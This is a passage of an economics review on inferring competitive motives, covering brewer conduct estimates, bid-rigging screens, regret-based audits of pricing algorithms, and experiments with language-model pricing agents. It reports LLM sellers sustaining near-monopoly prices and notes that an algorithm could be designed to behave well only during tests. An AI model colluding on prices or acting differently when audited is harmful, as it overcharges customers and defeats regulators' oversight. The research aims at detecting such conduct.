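A self-interested competitor also raises its prices a little when its rivals merge, because the rivals' products become more expensive. Miller and Weinberg therefore asked in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture* (2017) whether ABI's increase was larger than self-interest could explain. A 2016 version of their study, *The Market Power Effects of a Merger*, gives an example with three identical firms that each charge 1.00 for a product that costs 0.70 to make. If two of them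 merge and all remain self-interested, the merged firms charge 1.06 and the outsider charges 1.01. If the merged company and the outsider also put a weight of 0.5 on each other's profit, the prices rise to 1.10 and 1.07. The outsider's price is more revealing because the merger does not directly affect its costs.

Miller and Weinberg first used supermarket sales in 39 regions to estimate how readily customers switched between beers. They then estimated the weight that ABI and MillerCoors placed on each other's profit after the joint venture. In the 2016 version, their preferred estimate was w = 0.26, and other models of demand gave values from 0.25 to 0.34. In the published version, they calculated that the two companies' prices were 6–8% higher, and their markups 17–18% higher, than if both had been self-interested. Under the alternative demand assumptions in its supplement, the weight ranged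 from about 0.18 to 0.35 and was never close to zero.

The result depends on Miller and Weinberg's assumption that any unobserved changes in ABI's costs and demand in 2008 were similar to those of the importers. If ABI's costs had risen instead, it could have been acting purely in its own interest, but Miller and Weinberg calculate that its costs would have had to rise by about 13%, and public company documents show no sign of this. The recession is harder to dismiss because it began at about the same time and may have made high prices easier to sustain. Prices stayed high during the recovery, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

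They also assume that w was zero before the joint venture, which a later model gives reason to doubt. In *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (2021), Miller, Sheu and Weinberg treat the beer market as a repeated game in which one brewer leads on price. They estimate that this arrangement raised profits 17% above the competitive level in 2006 and 2007, and 22% above it in 2010 and 2011. If so, the brewers were coordinating before 2008, and the joint venture strengthened an existing arrangement. The brewers in this model follow the leader because doing so is profitable, so the model explains high prices without assuming that any brewer cares about a rival's profit.

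### When a cartel looks competitive

Collusion that relies on threats is a deeper problem for the method. Corts (1999) showed in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power* that the conduct parameter can be badly wrong when firms interact over time. The method infers conduct from how prices respond to demand, but a cartel's price can be high yet hardly respond.

The two earlier firms, with a cost of 20 and demand of P = 80 − Q, could collude fully by selling 15 units each at a price of 50. They might keep this price whatever happens so that neither can mistake an adjustment for cheating. If demand then rotates around this point, the price stays at 50. An analyst using the method would conclude that the firms have a cost of 50 and sell at cost, and would therefore mistake a successful cartel for perfect competition (θ = 0) or extreme spite (w = −1).

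The estimated weight can change even when the firms' motives do not. Suppose both firms are self-interested and respond to any cheating by competing permanently. If each sells 18 units, each earns 432 per round, compared with 400 under competition. A firm that cheats can earn 441 once, so cheating is not worthwhile if each round has at least a 22% chance of being followed by another. If each sells 15 units, each earns 450, but cheating then earns 506, so the chance of another round must be at least 53%. An analyst who knew the firms' cost would calculate w = ⅓ in the first case and w = 1 in the second, although only the chance of another round had changed.

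Genesove and Mullin accept that the objection applies to sugar, because their direct measure of conduct varied with the seasons. They argue that a method should be judged by its results, and that the error in this case was small. But the refiners had little market power, and Corts expected the method to fail mainly where market power is large, so their check provides little evidence about how well the method works on successful cartels.

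Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, offers a solution that requires data on individual firms. When the temptation to cheat forces a cartel to lower its price, every member's margin falls by the same amount in a given month. Comparing firms within the same month removes this effect. If the slope of demand is −1 and two firms are self-interested, a firm that sells one unit more than the other should have a margin that is 1 higher. If they are colluding, the difference should be 2. Puller derives the result for identical firms, although the comparison works only if their outputs differ. It also assumes that the cartel earns as much as its threats allow, which would not be true of the two firms with the fixed price.

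Miller and Weinberg avoid the objection in another way, by inferring a change in conduct from a merger rather than relying on how prices respond to demand. This protects their evidence that competition weakened, but it does not show that the weight of 0.26 is a stable trait that would predict the brewers' behaviour under different conditions.

Other recent work tests complete models of conduct against one another. Each model implies a cost, which should not change with things unrelated to production. In the earlier example, suppose the price rises to 53.3 after demand rotates. Self-interest implies a cost of 20 before and after. Full collusion implies that the cost fell from 0 to −13, and spite with w = −0.5 implies that it rose from 30 to 37, so self-interest fits best. In *Testing Firm Conduct*, Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023) recommend a version of this approach that compares how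 badly the models fit, because all of them are likely to be partly wrong. They also provide a way to check whether the data can distinguish the models. In their application, some commonly used data had no power to do so.

*A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) tests whether prices are easier to predict when firms suspected of colluding are treated as one firm. The test requires the investigator to already suspect particular firms.

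*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) estimates the weight for large batteries in the Australian electricity market, where different owners often use the same company's bidding software. The study calculates how small changes to a battery's actual bids would have affected its own profit and the profits of other owners' batteries with the same software. If a change would have increased the battery's own profit but reduced the others', the decision not to make it suggests a positive weight on the others' profits. The study found a positive weight only where the software company's share was above 30%. It allowed only weights between 0 and 1, so it could not have detected spite.

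### Bids that no competitor would make

Procurement auctions allow a test of whether firms compete that needs no estimate of their costs. The buyer invites sealed bids for a job, such as repairing a bridge, and pays the lowest bidder the amount it bid to do the work. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) examined about 7,000 auctions held by Japanese municipalities and 78,000 held by a national ministry. Many losing bids were slightly above the winning bid, but surprisingly few were extremely close to it.

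In its extreme form, this pattern is incompatible with competition. Suppose a firm regularly bids 100 and wins 30% of the time. Because rivals' bids are hardly ever between 100 and 102, it would still win 29.8% of the time if it bid 102. If the job costs 80, its expected profit would rise from 6 to about 6.6. The firm would gain even if the job cost nothing, because its expected revenue would rise from 30 to 30.4. A higher cost makes the increase more attractive because the firm gives up less profit on each job it fails to win. Raising the bid by 2% would lower expected profit only if it reduced the firm's wins by about 2% or more.

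The argument allows firms to have different costs, to know things about each other and to face conditions that the observer cannot see. A competitive firm may misjudge one auction, but it should not keep missing the same easy profit over hundreds of them. The main restriction is that winning one job must not change the cost of later ones, which excludes firms that run out of workers or learn from experience.

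Chassang and colleagues also found that reducing bids by 2% would have more than quadrupled the number of wins in both sets of auctions. A competitive firm could reasonably decline to do this only if its profit margin was below about 2.6% of its bid. But with such a thin margin, even a small increase in the bid would considerably raise the profit on each job, which makes the failure to bid higher more puzzling. The two tests together are therefore more informative than either alone. Spite doesn't explain the pattern either, because a spiteful firm would have an extra reason to bid lower and take jobs from its rivals, and raising its bid would not benefit those rivals as long as it kept winning.

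Collusion is a more natural explanation. If the members of a cartel have agreed who should win, the others can bid high enough to avoid winning by accident. In support of this, the gap was much clearer when bids were above 90% of the reserve price, the most that the buyer would pay, than when they were below 80%. Japan's competition authority had accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids. The gap disappeared in three of them after the investigations began. The firms in the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

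Other tests look for signs of collusion that costs cannot easily explain. A dairy that already supplies a school may keep winning the contract because its deliveries are cheaper, but when two competitive bids are almost equal, it should be about as likely to lose as to win. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues applied this idea to auctions for school milk in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati had colluded in the 1980s. *Collusion in Public Procurement*, a review of this research by Chassang and Kawai (2025), shows that about 80% of narrow winners around Cincinnati were existing suppliers, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio the two shares were similar.

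They also describe Japanese auctions in which firms had to bid again because every first bid was too high. The lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the first bids were almost tied. The firms in second and third place swapped positions about half the time.

### Why passing does not prove competition

Chassang and colleagues' 2019 version, *Data Driven Regulation*, calls tests of this kind "safe" because competitive firms always pass them. This avoids falsely accusing innocent firms, but guilty ones may pass too. A cartel could fill the suspicious gap by having a losing firm bid just above the winner. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) studies a cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino whose bids resembled competition.

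Firms may also learn what investigators look for. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed a group of firms after an intervention and found that their new bids passed a test for bid-rigging. Other evidence suggested the firms were still colluding and had changed their bids to hide it. A clean result is therefore more convincing if the firms did not know about the test when they bid.

A failed test shows that at least some bids did not maximise the firm's profit from the auction in question, given what it knew. This doesn't prove collusion, because the firm may have been careless or may have wanted to keep workers free for a better job.

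### From a weight to an agreement

In the summary of their beer study, Miller and Weinberg write that the brewers act "as if" they receive about 26% of their rivals' profits. They could act this way because they own shares in a rival, have a secret agreement, or fear a price war. The estimate doesn't show that Anheuser-Busch InBev wanted MillerCoors to do well or its own customers to do badly.

Evidence about intent has to come from outside the sales data. In a later case, the US Department of Justice quoted an ABI strategy called the Conduct Plan, whose goals included "yielding the highest level of followership in the short-term". The plan shows that ABI wanted competitors to follow its prices, but not that they agreed to do so.

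The distinction matters in court because, as Chassang and Kawai explain, American law punishes conspiracies to fix prices but not tacit collusion. Suspicious bids rarely justify legal action on their own. Most usable evidence about cartels comes from members who confess in return for leniency.

A buyer who cannot prove that firms have an agreement can still test whether threats keep prices high. Some Japanese municipalities introduced a minimum price, which limits how far a cartel can cut prices to punish a disloyal member. If firms are competing, a minimum price should either raise prices or make no difference. Chassang and Kawai report that in auctions where collusion was likely, winning bids fell and more firms took part. This makes sense if fear of punishment had stopped firms from undercutting each other, but not if goodwill had, because a minimum price gives them no reason to like each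 other less.

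## Audits of pricing algorithms and tests for coordinated behaviour

A pricing algorithm's objective can be much easier to identify than a firm's, because the algorithm's designers choose its reward. But knowing the reward may not be enough to predict harm to customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning algorithms compete as sellers in a simulated market. Each algorithm was rewarded only for its own profit and could not communicate with the others, yet they learned to keep their prices above the competitive level.

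### High prices from a harmless reward

The sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price. Each seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates after each round. In this experiment the estimates also depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round, so a seller could learn to react to a rival's price cut.

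To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited for prices to settle, forced one seller to cut its price for one round, and then let both algorithms set prices again. The rival cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) uses a market with the same costs and demand, so we can calculate why this reaction matters. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.473 and a monopolist would charge 1.925. With 100 potential customers, two sellers charging the monopoly price each earn 33.7 a round. A seller who cuts to 1.66 earns 41.2 while the rival's price stays high, a gain of about 7.4. But if the cut leads to even one round at the competitive price, the seller earns only 22.3 in that round, and this loss of about 11.5 outweighs the gain.

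The researchers had built both sellers to place a weight of w = 0 on each other's profit, so an investigator who estimated this weight perfectly might have cleared them. An algorithm can therefore still behave harmfully when its reward looks harmless.

The forced price cut also helps to distinguish high prices sustained by the threat of punishment from those caused by learning mistakes. Some Q-learning sellers reach high prices although they keep no record of what the rival charged, so they can't be punishing price cuts. Their prices are high because they misjudge how profitable the alternatives are. Such a seller wouldn't react immediately if an experimenter forced the rival to cut its price. Customers pay too much in both cases, but a better learning algorithm might solve the problem only when mistakes are the cause.

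Researchers disagree about how often algorithms learn real threats. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a study by den Boer and colleagues which concluded that the 2020 simulations were not enough to show that these algorithms systematically learn collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin found that prices can look collusive merely because the algorithms explore too little. In real markets, Assad and colleagues found that German petrol prices rose substantially where two competing stations had both switched to algorithmic pricing.

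### An audit that needs only one seller's records

A regulator can rarely force a seller to cut its price. Reading the seller's code may not help either, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to predict from its code. The regulator could test the algorithm in simulation, but a seller could design it to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. Hartline and colleagues therefore propose auditing the data that an algorithm records while in use.

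They treat a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the best response to the market, including whatever its rivals are doing. A seller can meet this standard alone, even if all its rivals are colluding. The audit works as follows:

1. For every round, the seller records its price, the share of customers who bought, and the probability with which the algorithm would have chosen each price.
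2. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose the algorithm chooses 0.50 with a probability of 10%, and 40% of customers buy at that price. The auditor counts sales at 0.50 as 4 when the algorithm chooses this price and as 0 when it chooses another. On average this gives 0.4, which is correct.
3. For each price that the seller used, the auditor looks for the replacement that would have raised profit most. The sum of these gains, averaged over all rounds, is the calibrated regret.
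4. The auditor repeats step 3 for every production cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The seller passes if this regret, plus a margin for sampling error, is below a threshold.

Step 4 infers the seller's cost by adapting the method that Nekipelov and colleagues used to infer what a click was worth to advertisers.

The audit covers one run of the algorithm, not the algorithm itself. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and the competitive one runs, the seller passes.

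### Why one fixed price is the wrong comparison

The studies of auctions measured regret against the best fixed bid. Hartline and colleagues give an example of why this benchmark is too lenient for an audit. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while the second seller always charges 0.66.

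The first seller earns an average of 0.178 a round. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so the seller has no regret by that measure. But if it had kept the price of 0.30 and replaced 0.66 with 0.60, it would have earned 0.191. Calibrated regret detects this because it considers each price separately. The weaker measure misses the seller's failure to compete for the other buyers because the seller's special knowledge raises its overall profit.

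Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that the weaker measure can fail even when nobody has special knowledge. Many learning algorithms favour whichever price would have earned the most so far. In some markets, a rival who understands this can steer such an algorithm into charging above the competitive price in a large share of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than they could in equilibrium, and neither has lasting regret about not choosing a single fixed price.

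If both sellers' calibrated regret shrinks to zero, this cannot happen. Their prices then approach a correlated equilibrium, in which neither seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another. If only one seller meets this standard, the other may still be able to steer it, but will fail the audit if it does.

How low prices must then fall depends on the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) discusses markets where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. If prices in such a market can change only in fixed steps, each seller's average profit in a correlated equilibrium is at most the margin of a single step.

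### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit works only if the algorithm has some chance of choosing each price in every round. Other algorithms can meet this condition by mixing in random prices, but that can cost the seller money. With 19 possible prices and a minimum probability of 1% for each, the algorithm would have to choose at random in 19% of rounds. The seller may also have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as a preference for 2.99 over 3.00.

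The 2025 version removes this requirement by assuming the worst about untried prices. Since demand does not rise with price, the auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price that the algorithm might have chosen in that round. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 always charges 0.50 and sells to 40% of customers, for a profit of 0.16. The auditor must allow that 0.60 might have sold just as well, for a profit of 0.20, or that 0.45 might have sold to everyone, for a profit of 0.35. The seller therefore fails even if 0.50 is the best price. If the seller also tries 0.45 and a few higher prices, the auditor has to assume much less. Hartline and colleagues accept this burden on sellers, and prove that no audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret can be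 more lenient in the long run.

The audit needs a lot of data. Let k be the number of possible prices, M the highest price, r the regret threshold, π the lowest probability of any price in use, and δ the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. This number of rounds is enough:

2 × log(2k²/δ) × (kM/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

The calculated requirement is about 17 million rounds when there are five possible prices of up to 1, each is chosen at least 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.05 and the chance of error is 5%. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the method suits busy online markets better than most other markets.

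### When a high cost excuses a high price

The search over costs protects honest sellers whose costs the auditor doesn't know, but it can also protect colluding ones. Hartline and colleagues showed this by simulating two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and no memory of each other's prices. After a million rounds, the sellers had usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium's prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

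The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor considered only costs close to 0.1, but pass if the auditor allowed costs of up to 0.3.

This follows from the demand in this market. When the second seller charges 0.65, the share of buyers who choose the first seller is about 0.94 minus the first seller's price. The best price for a self-interested first seller is then halfway between its cost and 0.94. At a cost of 0.1 this is 0.52, and at a cost of 0.26 it is 0.60, the price the seller actually charged. But 0.60 is also the best price for a seller with a cost of 0.1 that puts a weight of about w = 1 on its rival's profit. As in the earlier example, where one price fitted three different costs, we cannot separate cost from motive using the price alone.

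The search over costs can also hide spite. Against the same rival, a seller with a cost of 0.1 and w = −0.5 would charge the same price as a self-interested seller with a cost of 0.02. An auditor who considered a cost of 0.02 plausible would see nothing unusual in the price.

The demonstration compares the estimated regrets with the threshold without the margin for error in step 5. These algorithms explored in only 1% of rounds and spread that exploration over 19 prices, so the audit's formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, although no seller in this market could earn more than 0.95 a round. Under the full procedure, any seller with this record would fail, whatever costs the auditor allowed. The demonstration shows a weakness in the audit's principle, but in an actual audit these sellers would fail for lack of data before that weakness mattered.

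Hartline and colleagues reply that regulators should investigate the market to find out which costs are reasonable. American competition law bans some practices outright and judges others by their purpose and effects. The audit could serve as a rule of the first kind, while the investigation of costs would fall under the second. Companies that supply pricing software could also log the costs that sellers enter. These logs would help when an algorithm finds a collusive price by itself, but less when a seller deliberately enters a false cost.

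Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller with a poor algorithm also has high regret. The paper argues that this is acceptable, since good algorithms are easy to obtain and a business has little reason to use a bad one. This is a reasonable basis for a rule about conduct, but a poor one for accusing someone of bad intentions. In the demonstration, for example, the sellers' prices were high because their estimates of profit were inaccurate.

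### Looking for coordination in a group's choices

Another approach tests whether the choices of a whole group could be jointly efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. It builds on Afriat's 1967 theorem, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains for a single agent.

Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear for 9. Later, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys one apple and four pears, again for 9. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 6. The first choice implies that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function in which more fruit is better can explain both.

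Afriat's theorem extends this check to any number of rounds. The observer looks for numbers u and λ for each round, with λ above zero, such that for every pair of rounds s and t

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of basket s at round t's prices − cost of basket t at those prices).

Here u_t is the utility of the basket chosen in round t, and λ_t is the value of a little more money in that round. Some utility function explains all the choices if and only if such numbers exist, and the observer can use them to construct one. The observer can quickly check whether they exist with linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities.

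*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) applies a group version of the test to radars that share a limited supply of power. An aircraft varies its movements, which act as prices, and observes how the radars divide their power. *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reverses the roles, so that a radar observes drones that try to limit their visibility as a group. In both cases, the group passes the test if each member's choices satisfy inequalities like Afriat's.

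The 2025 test requires the observer to know the changing constraint and each member's choice in every round. The 2022 test needs only the group's total and a minimum for each member's share, but it replaces the linear programme with a problem that is harder to solve because some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Neither test needs much data, and the simulations used three agents and ten rounds.

The 2022 test correctly accepted a simulated group that coordinated, but also wrongly accepted 5 of 100 groups whose members had acted at random. The 2025 version allows for noisy measurements by calculating how far the inequalities would have to be relaxed, and how likely noise alone is to require that much. The group passes if this probability is above a chosen level. The chance of missing real coordination is guaranteed to be no higher than this level. In simulations, groups that acted at random were more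 likely to pass as the noise increased. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest raising the level close to 100% to exclude them. This worked for the coordinated groups they simulated, but the guarantee would then allow the test to miss nearly every coordinated group.

A more serious problem is that the test can mistake independent behaviour for coordination, although Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that it can distinguish the two. Afriat's inequalities apply to each member separately, so two strangers who face the same prices and each spend their own money as well as they can will satisfy them and pass as a coordinated group. The error rates come from comparing coordinated agents with random ones, so they measure how well the test detects purposeful behaviour, not how often it would wrongly flag independent agents who each maximise their own utility.

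Even real coordination may be harmless to outsiders. Snow and Krishnamurthy's other examples include vehicles that save fuel by travelling together and power stations that share the work of meeting demand. A cartel can also be efficient for its members, but the test does not measure effects on customers, so it cannot distinguish a cartel from a well-run electricity grid.

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling's poker scores are based on how each player's decisions changed the others' expected winnings, and one score includes the harm to the victim. A test for joint efficiency, by contrast, could not detect collusion in that game if it covered all three players, because their winnings always add up to zero, so every result is efficient.

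A similar calculation works for the Q-learning sellers. When the first seller charges 0.60 instead of its best price of 0.52, these are the average effects per round:

| | Effect of charging 0.60 instead of 0.52 |
|---|---|
| First seller | −0.007 |
| Second seller | +0.013 |
| Customers | −0.030 |

The first seller gives up profit, the rival gains about twice that amount, and customers lose more than the rival gains. An investigator would expect this pattern from collusion, but here a learning error caused it. The accidental colluders in the poker simulation posed the same problem. To apply such a measure to a market, an investigator would also need to know the sellers' costs and demand for their products.

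### Language models that set prices

Firms can also have a language model set prices according to written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, tested GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. As Garra describes the study, each model received the recent history of prices and its own notes from the previous round. There were two versions of the instructions, and both asked for the highest long-run profit. The first warned against actions that undermine profitability, and the second mentioned aggressive pricing and that lower prices sell more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, and higher with the first, where profits were often close to those of a monopoly.

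The researchers then reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced a model's notes with text expressing worry about a price war. When they restarted the market, the model charged more than it had the first time. This is better evidence that such worries raise prices than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices.

Garra repeated the main experiment with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first instructions, 76% of 21 runs ended above the competitive price of 1.473, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price of 1.925. With the second, 29% ended above the competitive price and none above the monopoly price. Garra then tested three ways to bring prices down, with seven runs for each combination. The percentages show where the average price lay between the competitive level (0%) and the monopoly level (100%):

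| Condition | First instructions | Second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.730 (57%) | 1.398 (−17%) |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.582 (24%) | 1.453 (−4%) |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.508 (8%) | 1.432 (−9%) |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 (−37%) | 1.290 (−57%) |

The percentages in the last row use different benchmarks because adding another seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38. The penalty result is the most interesting for inferring motives. The models saw only their profit after the penalty, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. The lower prices therefore suggest that the models were responding to profit and not only to the wording of their instructions, though there were only seven runs.

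These experiments measure prices and profits, not utilities. To see the difference, we can treat each round as a separate game and calculate the w that would explain the average prices without an intervention. Under the first instructions, w = 0.54, which looks like considerable goodwill towards the rival. Under the second, w = −0.22, which looks like mild spite. Yet both sets of instructions told the model to maximise its own user's profit, and neither asked it to care about the rival's. The weights reflect how the model pursued that goal, and perhaps how badly it did so.

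Reactions to a rival's prices are also hard to interpret. In the GPT-4 study, sellers followed their rival's previous price more closely with the first instructions, which fits the idea that rewards and punishments kept prices high. In Garra's experiment, sellers followed it more closely with the second instructions, where prices were lower. Following a rival's price is therefore not enough to identify collusion, because competitive sellers also have good reasons to do it.

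Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1 and controlled how patient the sellers were by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
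| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The theory of repeated games predicts the effect of patience, because a threat of future punishment means little to a seller who ignores the future. This effect also fits self-interest better than goodwill, since a seller who valued its rival's profit would keep prices high even in the short run. The result for three sellers is harder to explain, although they took longer than two to reach stable prices. Keppo and colleagues deliberately leave the models' reasoning aside and argue that high prices harm customers whatever the cause.

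The way a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the instructions. Bichler and colleagues studied sellers of identical products, where undercutting a rival by the smallest step wins every customer. They first had models play others with the same set-up. Models that saw the full price history and named one price per round could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when models saw a summary of their own past profits and chose a set of probabilities for the next 25 rounds. When the researchers combined different set-ups, one model sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

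An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss these differences. The calibrated-regret audit avoids this by using market records, but it needs the probability of every price. A model that chooses probabilities supplies them directly. For a model that names a single price, Hartline and colleagues show how to estimate the probabilities from the prices charged over a period, as long as the seller's behaviour changes slowly. A model that holds a high price for many rounds and then suddenly undercuts its rival would break that condition.

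## Tests on language model agents

An instruction such as "maximise profit" is only one influence on how a language model plays. Training may also incline it to share, compete or give way, and researchers have begun to estimate such inclinations from the model's choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated them in three games and tested whether an estimate from one game predicted choices in another.

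### Preferences and habits of choice

Abels and colleagues describe each outcome by the model's own payoff X, its partner's payoff Y and a benefit to the environment E, which neither player receives as money. The model's utility is proportional to

m × [(1 − s)X + sY] − e × |X − Y| + g × E.

Here m is the weight on money, s is the share of that weight on the partner's money, e is the dislike of unequal payoffs and g is the weight on the environment. A negative e means the model prefers unequal payoffs. The absolute values of m, e and g add up to 1. If e is zero, the weight on the partner's payoff is w = s/(1 − s), so s = 0 is self-interest and s = ½ means w = 1.

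Five more numbers describe how the model turns this utility into choices: the precision of its logit choice, a discount on later rounds, the probability that it considers only the current round, a tendency to repeat or avoid its last action, and the probability that it lapses and picks at random.

These numbers matter for judging motives in one of the games, where players contribute to a public good. Suppose each token the model contributes returns 0.6 tokens to the model and gives the partner 0.8, and the partner always copies the model's previous contribution. The model then loses 0.4 tokens now for each token it contributes but gains 0.8 in the next round. A self-interested model will contribute if it plans ahead and values the next round at least half as much as this one. A model that considers only the current round will contribute only if 0.8w is above 0.4, which means that w, the weight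 it gives to the partner's payoff, must be above ½. An observer who wrongly assumed the model was short-sighted would therefore mistake a self-interested planner for an altruist. As with punishment, the last round helps to tell the two apart, because a contribution made then brings no later return.

Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and habits together. They calculate how probable the observed choices would have been under each combination of preferences and habits, which gives a range of plausible combinations. The starting assumptions favour careful, far-sighted play, so the method infers lapses or short-sightedness only if the observed choices support it. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from habits. The weights must also add up to 1, because otherwise precision and the size of the utility would be impossible to tell apart.

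### Generous answers and selfish play

The experiment used Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, three open models with about 30 billion parameters each. They are much smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026. The models played the public goods game and two others. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they keep unless their joint contributions reach a threshold. In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

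Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds, with varying returns, initial wealth for the players and environmental stakes. The models played 100 of them ten times each, which helped show how consistent their choices were. The partner was a script that followed a fixed rule, such as copying the model or punishing a low contribution for one round, and the prompt included this rule.

The models also took 15 choice tests. Ten were established, including the choices between two divisions of money that Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk had given to students, and five were new. Most of the decisions involved a passive recipient or a donation to an environmental cause, and had no later rounds.

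When the prompt did not say what to value, all three models weighed their own and the recipient's payoffs about equally in the battery (w ≈ 1). In every game, however, their estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Their weight on the environment was also much lower in the games than in the battery. Anyone who had screened these models with the battery would therefore have expected strong altruism from models that played mostly for themselves.

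Poor planning cannot explain the whole difference. Abels and colleagues used the battery estimates to predict choices in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan, and the models still earned more for themselves than predicted. A model may give less weight to the payoff of a partner that evidently follows a script, but the study did not test this explanation. Similarly, people overbid less in Bartling and Netzer's auctions when a computer replaced their rival.

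### When the instructions supply the preferences

Abels and colleagues next gave the models 24 personas, each a short description of what to care about. Twenty-three had a numerical target, such as s = 1 for a persona that cares only about other people's payoffs. The estimates correlated with the targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game, compared with 0.83 in the battery.

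These correlations are high partly because many of the targets are extreme. Personas meant to ignore the partner's payoff had an average s of 0.05 in the games, and those meant to care only about it had 0.93. Finer differences mostly disappeared, with targets of ⅓ and ½ for the weight on money producing average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. An intended taste for inequality of −0.5 was estimated at −0.27, so the method could easily underestimate a moderate wish to see others do worse.

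The same instruction also produced different estimates in different games. A persona that cares only about the environment should have g = 1. The average estimate was 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.879 in the public goods game, but 0.423 in the common-pool game. The model may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-pool game, that game may have been worse at revealing the preference, or the assumed utility or planning model may fit it badly.

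The researchers tested whether such departures from the instructions were systematic by fitting their model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicting choices in the rest. It predicted better than a version that assumed the instructed preferences, even when that version could adjust all five habits of choice. It also predicted better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect play. Estimating preferences and allowing for imperfect play therefore both improved the predictions.

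The harder test used all the numbers estimated in one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. In most cases the predictions were at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner who knew the persona's intended preferences. Estimates from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games. Predictions of payoffs were less reliable, and estimates from the common-pool game always predicted payoffs in the public goods game less accurately than the perfect planner did.

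A perfect planner is a fairly weak baseline for predicting play, since real models make mistakes. The habits of choice also carried over, so the preferences may not fully explain the successful predictions. However, the estimated preferences agreed across games, and estimates of the taste for inequality were usually closer to each other than to the instructions. Some departures from the instructions were therefore consistent features of how a model played its persona.

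### Where spite would have to hide

The utility function cannot represent ordinary spite, because s cannot be negative. The inequality term is only a partial substitute. The total weight on the partner's payoff is ms + e when the model is ahead of its partner and ms − e when it is behind. These weights add up to 2ms, which is never negative, so at most one of them can be negative.

One persona, which cares equally about its own payoff and about greater inequality (m = ½, s = 0, e = −½), shows how odd the substitute is. When it is ahead, its utility is proportional to X − ½Y, which is spite with w = −½. When it is behind, its own payoff cancels out, leaving only the partner's. It would then give up its entire payoff to make the partner richer, because that widens the gap.

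The estimator would therefore misclassify a model with w = −0.5 in both positions. The model would appear to prefer inequality if it were usually ahead and to dislike it if it were usually behind. If it were ahead about as often as behind, the two effects could offset each other, and the model might look like a self-interested player who makes mistakes. The finding that models without a persona gave the partner almost no weight has the same limitation, because we would expect an estimate at the lowest permitted value from either self-interest or mild spite.

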